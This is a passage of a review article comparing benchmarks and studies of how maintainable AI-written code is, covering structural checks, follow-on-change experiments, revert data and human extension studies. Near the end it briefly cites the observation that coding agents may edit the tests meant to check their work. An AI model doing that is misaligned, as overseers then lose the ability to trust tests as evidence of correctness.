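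Each case targets one of nine dimensions of maintainability. The researchers tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, some working as agents and others answering directly.

| Dimension | What good code does | Cases | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 48% |
| Reuse | Uses the project's existing logic | 3 | 32% |
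| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate components | 2 | 15% |
| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without special cases | 2 | 41% |
| Interface discipline | Keeps interfaces narrow and parts interchangeable | 2 | 26% |
| Dependency control | Makes modules rely only on what they need | 2 | 4% |
| Testability | Avoids hidden use of the clock or random numbers | 3 | 45% |
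| State ownership | Gives changeable data a clear owner | 2 | 59% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and similar work out of core logic | 2 | 48% |

Each dimension has two or three cases, so adding more could easily change the ranking. The percentages also include solutions that failed the functional tests or did not compile, so dependency control's 4% does not mean that 96% of the solutions had bad dependencies.

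The first case shows how the checks work. The starting project has a function called `add`, which other code calls with several types of number. The model must make it work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. It may not edit the code that calls the function. Most models wrote a separate version for each type:

```cpp
int       add(int x, int y)             { return x + y; }
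float     add(float x, float y)         { return x + y; }
double    add(double x, double y)       { return x + y; }
long long add(long long x, long long y) { return x + y; }
```

C++ also allows a template, a single definition in which `T` stands for whatever type the caller uses:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

The template and the four separate versions both give the right sums, so both pass the functional tests. The structural check requires a general definition, such as a template, and allows at most one version written for a specific type. The template passes, and the four separate versions fail both requirements. Zhu and colleagues reason that the next numeric type will need another copy in the design with separate versions but no change to the template. Of the 23 configurations, 17 produced the separate versions.

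Across the suite, 23 configurations and 21 cases give 483 outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of the 483 |
|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 36.2% |
| Failed only the functional tests | 31.5% |
| Passed the functional tests but had the wrong structure | 13.3% |
| Failed both checks | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 8.7% |

The 13.3% refers to the 64 outcomes that an ordinary benchmark would have counted as successes. About 27% of the 239 solutions that behaved correctly had the wrong structure, which is a more useful figure. The 27% is lower than the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected, but the two studies used different tasks, languages and standards, so the figures aren't really comparable.

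Three cases account for 48 of the 64. One is the `add` function, and another asks the model to refactor code for reuse. In the third, which passes data from one module to the next, 15 configurations put checks or extra processing in the function that passes the data, when they belonged in the receiving module. Without those three cases, the headline figure would be much smaller.

Agents solved 45% of the cases on average and models answering directly solved 28%. The agents could read the project but not run commands, so unlike normal coding agents, they couldn't compile their code before submitting it. Each configuration had only one attempt per case.

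### Who decides what counts as good design

The three studies differ in whose standards they apply. METR used the current maintainers' judgment, SWE-Shield uses what a project's reviewers said in the past, and Zhu's group wrote its own rules from general software engineering principles.

General principles are the easiest to dispute. In the `add` case, a sensible developer might prefer the four separate versions because they state exactly which types the function supports. The template also accepts any other type with a `+` operator, including text, which it would join together. If the project will only ever need four types, making future types easier to add has no benefit. Parnas's comparison of two program designs had the same limitation.

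Structural checks can also reject good code. Another case in *Needle in the Repo* involves adding a new way to type in a search filter, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The project already has code that reads and validates filters, and a good solution passes the new text to it. The check looks for signs that the model has written a second validator, including any use of `std::stoi` or `std::isdigit`, two standard C++ functions for handling digits. It would therefore reject a solution that reused the existing code but called `std::isdigit` for some harmless purpose, and accept a second validator that avoided both functions and the other patterns it looks for. None of the 23 configurations solved this case.

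Zhu and colleagues tested each check on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, and adjusted it until it separated them reliably. But they wrote both the checks and the test solutions, and they don't report asking other developers whether they agreed with the verdicts. They have also published the cases and checks, which lets anyone inspect the rules but also lets model developers train on them.

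SWE-Shield is more tolerant of alternatives because a constraint can list several acceptable designs, and the judges can decide that it does not apply to an unusual solution. Two experienced developers found 90.4% of a sample of 374 extracted constraints valid, which is a good result for an automated method, but they were not the maintainers of those projects. A project's standards can also change, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

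FrontierCode does the most to address this problem. Each task's author must write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rules are too strict. The author must also try to get a lazy or incomplete patch past the rules, and write four solutions that should get different scores. Where possible, a language model adapts the tests to a patch's function names so that a different name doesn't cause a failure. Lu and colleagues say maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. The total of over 6,000 hours is about three years of full-time work, and the tasks cover only 36 projects.

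Some rules are debatable. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a program should use. The function adds the word "warning" and sends the message to the standard error stream, where programs usually report problems. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocking fault, so the patch gets zero. The maintainer has a good reason, because if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. Whether the fault justifies a zero is a matter of opinion, and another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment.

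### What reverted changes can reveal

If generated code that passes its tests is often badly designed, companies that use a lot of it might have trouble. The most direct sign would be a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

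Developers who took up AI tools also did not make a larger share of reverts afterwards. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, they were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If the company had been merging large amounts of unusable code, at least one of these measures would probably have shown it. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also say that reverts and quick fixes do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

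A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Developers rarely revert working code just because it is awkward. They work around it or tidy it up as part of another task. After a few weeks, a revert may be impractical because newer code depends on the change. The tangled changes that are hardest to maintain can therefore also be among the hardest to undo.

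The share of pull requests at this company that got any human review also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. METR's maintainers found most of the problems they objected to by reading the code, so a poor design can stay in place without objection if nobody reads the change carefully.

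The revert figures are also an indirect measure, because they count how many of a developer's pull requests are reverts, and those may undo a colleague's work. For the same reason, the finding that AI-labelled pull requests are less likely to be reverts doesn't show how often AI-written code gets reverted. Reverts per developer did go up, by an estimated 1.4 times, but pull requests went up by 1.8 times, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than either, by 2.6 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time for.

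Two weeks may be too short, because the extra work Mao and colleagues found in AI code appeared only over one to three months.

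## Testing how well the code takes the next change

Reverts and later bug fixes take months to accumulate, and many things besides design affect them. Researchers can get an answer sooner by having a person or an agent extend a program, then running execution tests on the extended version. Because the tests run after a follow-on change, a design that is hard to change can show up as a failed test or as extra work.

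The online shop's copied delivery rule, for example, would pass its tests until the rule changed and a maintainer missed a copy. But a failure after the change can also result from a difficult change, a weak maintainer, or starting code that was already wrong. To isolate the effect of the code, a study has to give the same maintainer the same change on different starting versions of the code.

### New requirements for short programs

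Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, built a benchmark of this kind called MaintainBench. It has more than 500 Python tasks, made by changing the requirements of problems from HumanEval and four other collections. There are four kinds of change, which would look something like this for the `delivery_total` function:

- A functional extension adds a feature that uses the existing one, such as a total for several orders.
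- An interface modification alters what goes in or comes out, such as returning the charge for each parcel as well as the total.
- A data structure transformation alters how the data is stored, such as replacing the list of weights with a dictionary of parcels.
- An error handling enhancement requires particular errors, such as one for a negative weight.

In the first stage, the system under test writes a program for the original problem. In the second, GPT-4o-mini adapts every system's program to the new requirement. Wang's group also built its own system, MaintainCoder, in which several AI agents plan the program's structure before writing it. The table compares four systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on competitive programming problems from CodeContests.

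| Author of the first version | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Pass@5 after the change | Lines changed | Share of lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% | 16.6 | 90.1% |
| AgentCoder | 62.5 | 7.28 | 18.2% | 18.5 | 44.9% |
| MapCoder | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% | 19.0 | 47.5% |
| MaintainCoder | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% | 17.4 | 23.2% |

MapCoder's programs have the best Maintainability Index of the four and the worst complexity, and they held up after the change about as well as the plain model's. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that static measures contradict each other and don't reflect maintenance effort is too sweeping, because it didn't hold when they repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model. In that test, the index and the complexity score put six systems in exactly the same order, which was nearly the order of their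 pass rates after the change.

The pass rates also mix maintainability with correctness. On the original CodeContests problems, GPT-4o-mini had a pass@5 of 18% and MaintainCoder 23%, so most of the starting programs were probably wrong. The second-stage model had to repair them as well as extend them, and MaintainCoder's lead may come partly from having more correct starting programs.

The share of lines changed is a doubtful measure too. GPT-4o-mini edited about 17 lines whether it started from its own program or from MaintainCoder's, but the share was smaller for MaintainCoder's because its programs are longer, at roughly 75 lines against 18. Wang's group prefers the relative figure because good refactoring can lengthen code, but a person would still have to read the extra lines. The published results include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from early 2025.

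### Long runs of changes

A single change may not expose a poor design. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imitates continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and testing after each one. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the target is a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

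Two agents work in rounds, up to 20 per task. One reads the tests that the code doesn't yet pass and writes at most five requirements. The other edits the code to meet them. After each round, the benchmark counts the passing tests and converts the count to a score from −1 to 1. If the old version passes 100 tests and the later version passes 150, a round that ends with 130 passing tests scores 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, and a round that ends with 90 scores −10 ÷ 100, or −0.1.

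The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ × (score of round i) ÷ Σ γⁱ

Later rounds count more when γ is above 1. With γ set to 2, an agent that scores 0.6 and then 0.2 gets 0.33, while one that scores 0.2 and then 0.6 gets 0.47. Chen and colleagues reason that clean early work should help in later rounds.

Of the 20 models tested, newer ones always scored higher than older ones from the same company. Only the two Claude Opus models got through more than half of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed, and most models managed this on fewer than a quarter. The results date from March 2026, so they leave out the current leading models.

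EvoScore can't show whether bad design caused an agent's failures. Each agent continues from its own work, so a strong model might manage to extend messy code that a weaker one couldn't. The later rounds also contain the harder requirements, because agents tend to finish the easy ones first.

Chen's group also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks the agents solved. On Pylint, 15 of the 20 models beat the developers more often than not, but all 20 lost to them on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agents' code looks tidy but is more complex underneath. They also found that the agents changed fewer lines than the developers, and suggest that the developers' extra lines went into better structure.

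That may be right, but the index can't confirm it. Comments sharply raise some versions of the index, and people write comments and documentation over seven months of work. The comparison also counts only wins and losses, so the developers' lead could be large or tiny.

Agents in SWE-CI inherit an architecture that people designed, whereas those in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) have to extend code they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no memory of writing it. It never sees the tests, and the specifications describe only what the program should do.

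One problem asks for a code search tool. The first checkpoint covers Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The benchmark measures two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

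mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 12 and three nine-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 72 and the others 12 each, so the erosion is 72 ÷ 108, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into two with complexities of 7 and 6 would reduce erosion to zero. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

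Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding near-identical branches for each new option. Agents may not routinely clean up their code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' refactoring consisted mostly of superficial edits such as adding annotations, while people made more varied structural improvements.

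Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measures on 473 human-maintained Python repositories. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based the 137 patterns partly on habits they had seen in generated code.

No agent in the paper solved a problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has newer models and also gives an isolated rate, which ignores tests from earlier checkpoints.

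| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the current checkpoint's tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.80% | 28.06% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.29% | 32.14% | 0.658 | 0.376 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.33% | 31.63% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.76% | 27.55% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.27% | 27.55% | 0.467 | 0.240 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three of 196 checkpoints. Its verbosity is now below the average for the human repositories, but its erosion is still well above theirs.

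In the benchmark, code gets worse on these measures and agents' success rates fall as problems go on. This doesn't show that one causes the other, and one of the benchmark's experiments suggests the link is weak. Orlanski's group gave three GPT models a prompt listing bad habits to avoid. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main reason for failures at later checkpoints, more than halving it should have helped. The result isn't conclusive, because the prompt may have distracted the model from the task.

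### The same agent on human code and agent code

Patel and colleagues designed their framework, CodeThread, to separate the inherited code from everything else. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps.

1. The researchers take the project as it stood before the original fix and empty the functions that the task concerns, keeping their names and inputs. An agent fills them in again from a written description. Its version must pass the existing tests without already solving the next step.
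2. The same agent then attempts the original task twice, once on top of its own version of the functions and once on top of the developers' version. The benchmark's usual tests grade both attempts.

The framework covers 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks in ten languages. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks on which all four models produced a usable first step. The totals below combine the published results for each task type.

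| Model | Resolved on human code | Resolved on its own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 |

The average loss is 5.5 points. The largest loss on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, in GLM 4.7's resolve rate on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 lost nothing overall, so the loss depends a lot on the model. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of code from five agents after it was merged into real projects, likewise reports that several measures of quality and maintenance differ more between agents than between agents and people.

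To find out what caused the loss, Patel's group looked at the cases where the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded on the human version. The group then used a statistical model to test which features of the code predicted the version the agent succeeded on. Differences between the two starting versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and length did not predict it.

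The only property of the starting code that mattered was a change in how it checks inputs or handles errors. Suppose the shop's developers wrote a postcode lookup that raises an error for an unknown postcode, and the agent's version returns nothing instead. The existing tests use only valid postcodes, so both versions pass. The next task is to show customers a message when the lookup raises an error, which the agent's version never does. Differences of this kind multiplied the odds that the next task would succeed only on the human version by 1.83, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 2.92. That would turn an even chance into about 65%.

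This explains only part of the loss. The full statistical model scored 0.069 on a scale from 0 (explains nothing) to 1 (perfect fit). A language model that examined the failures on agent code attributed only 20.6% of them to such a difference.

The set-up probably also hides some design problems. The agent filled in a few functions whose names, inputs and files the developers had already chosen, so it had little opportunity to organise the code badly. But the human code has an advantage unrelated to maintainability, because the final tests come from the developers' fix, which fitted their own version of the functions.

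### When the inherited code passes every earlier test

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison over sequences of three changes. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

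Agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own code (uncertainty range 4.1 to 7.2). The drop was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the code also had to pass the tests for all earlier changes, the drop was 14.0 points.

Pan and colleagues then asked whether the agents' code was hard to build on or simply wrong. They divided the pairs by whether the agent's code failed tests from an earlier change before the new task began. In the table, success means solving the new task and passing all earlier tests.

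| State of the agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes all earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

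When the agent's code had passed every test so far, the disadvantage disappeared. The final figure was +2.7, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to +6.1. About nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks came from code that was already failing earlier tests. Pan's group concludes that the debt agents leave behind is mainly unrepaired faults rather than code that is harder to maintain.

This comparison is the strongest evidence against the claim that test results are a poor guide to maintainability. When the same agent made the same change, agent-written code that passed the accumulated tests was about as good a base as the developers' own. On changes that succeeded from both starting points, agents used only about 3% more tokens when working from their own code than from the developers' code.

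The most important limitation of the result is how the favourable group was selected. An agent's code is in that group at the third change only if it passed the tests for the first two. If a clumsy first change made the second one fail, the sequence is excluded, even though a test of maintainability should detect such cases. This doesn't affect the second change, but the published figures combine it with the third.

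The +2.7 also depends on the stricter definition of success. On the new task alone the difference was −1.1, with a range of −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest loss is still possible.

The projects and changes were small as well. The median repository had 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changed 17 lines in a single file. Bad structure has little effect in a program that an agent can read in full. Of the 200 later changes, 55 had no functional connection to the earlier ones, so a badly designed earlier change might not have made them harder.

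The agents' code may also have looked more broken than it would in practice. Agents could not see the tests for earlier changes, which a real project would normally keep in the repository and run after every change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs, some of which may have occurred only because the agent and the developers chose different names. The loss on new tasks was still 4.4 points when Pan's group kept only the failures where the code ran but gave the wrong result.

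Passing tests can hide damage that appears only when the code changes again. In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work in Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement once, at the top of the file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and for the next. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` in new places. That code worked with the developers' version, but 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version, in code unrelated to the task at hand.

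Pan's group also tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including extra length, added complexity and the number of other parts of the program affected, and none predicted failure at the next step. But only 36 changes in the favourable group succeeded from the developers' code and not from the agents', so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

### How far the two experiments agree

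The overall losses were almost the same, 5.5 points in CodeThread and 5.6 in SWE-Maintain. In both experiments, static measures of the inherited code did not predict when an agent would fail on it. Both also attribute at least some of the losses to wrong or altered behaviour. Tests could detect the SWE-Maintain failures, but the agents couldn't run those tests. In CodeThread, the existing tests did not catch the changed error handling.

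CodeThread and SWE-Maintain disagree about code that passes its tests. Every agent-written starting point in CodeThread had passed the project's existing tests, so the fair comparison is with SWE-Maintain's favourable group. CodeThread found a loss of 5.5 points, which is outside the uncertainty range of the 1.1-point loss that SWE-Maintain found for that group.

Differences in the tasks could account for this. In CodeThread, the agent has just rewritten the functions that the next task concerns, so any oddity in them directly hinders that task. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later changes touched a file that an earlier developer patch had also changed. Size may matter too. The average loss in CodeThread was about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists mostly of small fixes, and about 7 on SWE-bench Pro, where changes often span several files. If that pattern is real, SWE-Maintain's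 small repositories should show little loss.

The models could also be the reason. GPT-5 showed no loss in CodeThread, and SWE-Maintain used newer models than any of CodeThread's four. Nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that running the tests for every earlier change as well as those for the current task catches much of what makes agents' code a poor base for other agents. Scores such as pass@k and SWE-bench's resolve rate come from one task at a time, so they don't provide that information.

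### When people make the next change

These experiments all used agents as the maintainers, whereas *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

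The second group took about as long to change code written with AI as code written without it. The quality of their code didn't differ significantly either, as measured by CodeHealth, a score that deducts points for code smells. The estimated benefit of the earlier AI use was small and highly uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, so AI saved time without obviously making the code harder for the next person to change.

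The experiment is unusually direct because it times someone else making the next change. But it took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions in a chat and developers decided how the code fitted together, so it doesn't cover agents that write a whole feature unsupervised. It also used a single application and one round of changes. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, but the completion-time result doesn't depend on CodeHealth.

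Borg and colleagues name two risks for future work, which are bloated code and developers who understand less because they hand more of the thinking to an assistant. On the second risk, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that in a newer experiment by Balepur and others, coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared on a later extension task done without the agent.

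These results are compatible because Borg's second group had never seen either kind of code, so they had no understanding to lose. Balepur's finding suggests that part of what makes code easy to change is the developer's understanding of it. Neither tests nor a score calculated from the code alone can measure that understanding.

### Whether agents and people need the same things

In both SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench, an agent resembles a newcomer to the project because it begins each change in a fresh session with only the code to go on. This suggests that clear structure should help an agent for the same reason it helps a new colleague. Unexpectedly, code measurements also seem to predict little about the work of either human or agent maintainers. After accounting for file size, Sjøberg's group found that code smells predicted little about how long professional developers took, and Patel's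 group found that complexity scores predicted little about when agents failed.

The differences could still be large. Long functions may slow an agent down less than they slow an experienced developer, but the agent may be less likely to notice that a function that returns nothing should raise an error, and more likely to copy the mistake. In another SWE-Maintain case, an agent reused its own faulty way of splitting text into lines and failed the next task for the same reason.

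Pan's group comes close to arguing that readable structure matters less once agents do the maintenance. It advises practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". That advice goes further than the evidence, which covers only agents continuing their own work in small Python projects. In the `xrange` case, two rounds of tests missed structural drift that a reviewer might have caught.

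A broader version of the argument compares agents to the FORTRAN compiler, which let programmers stop writing machine code by hand. If agents became as dependable, people might stop caring how generated code is organised. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes FORTRAN as a useful precedent but points out that agents, unlike compilers, guess at intentions that nobody has fully spelled out and may edit the tests meant to check their work.

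Borg and colleagues argue the opposite, that "human developers must remain able to manually evolve source code" whoever or whatever wrote it. Current practice is somewhere in between. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers don't simply trust what an agent produces. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted coding agents. Nobody can review that much code as closely as before, so reviewers have to rely more on tests, or on a structure clear enough to check without reading every line.
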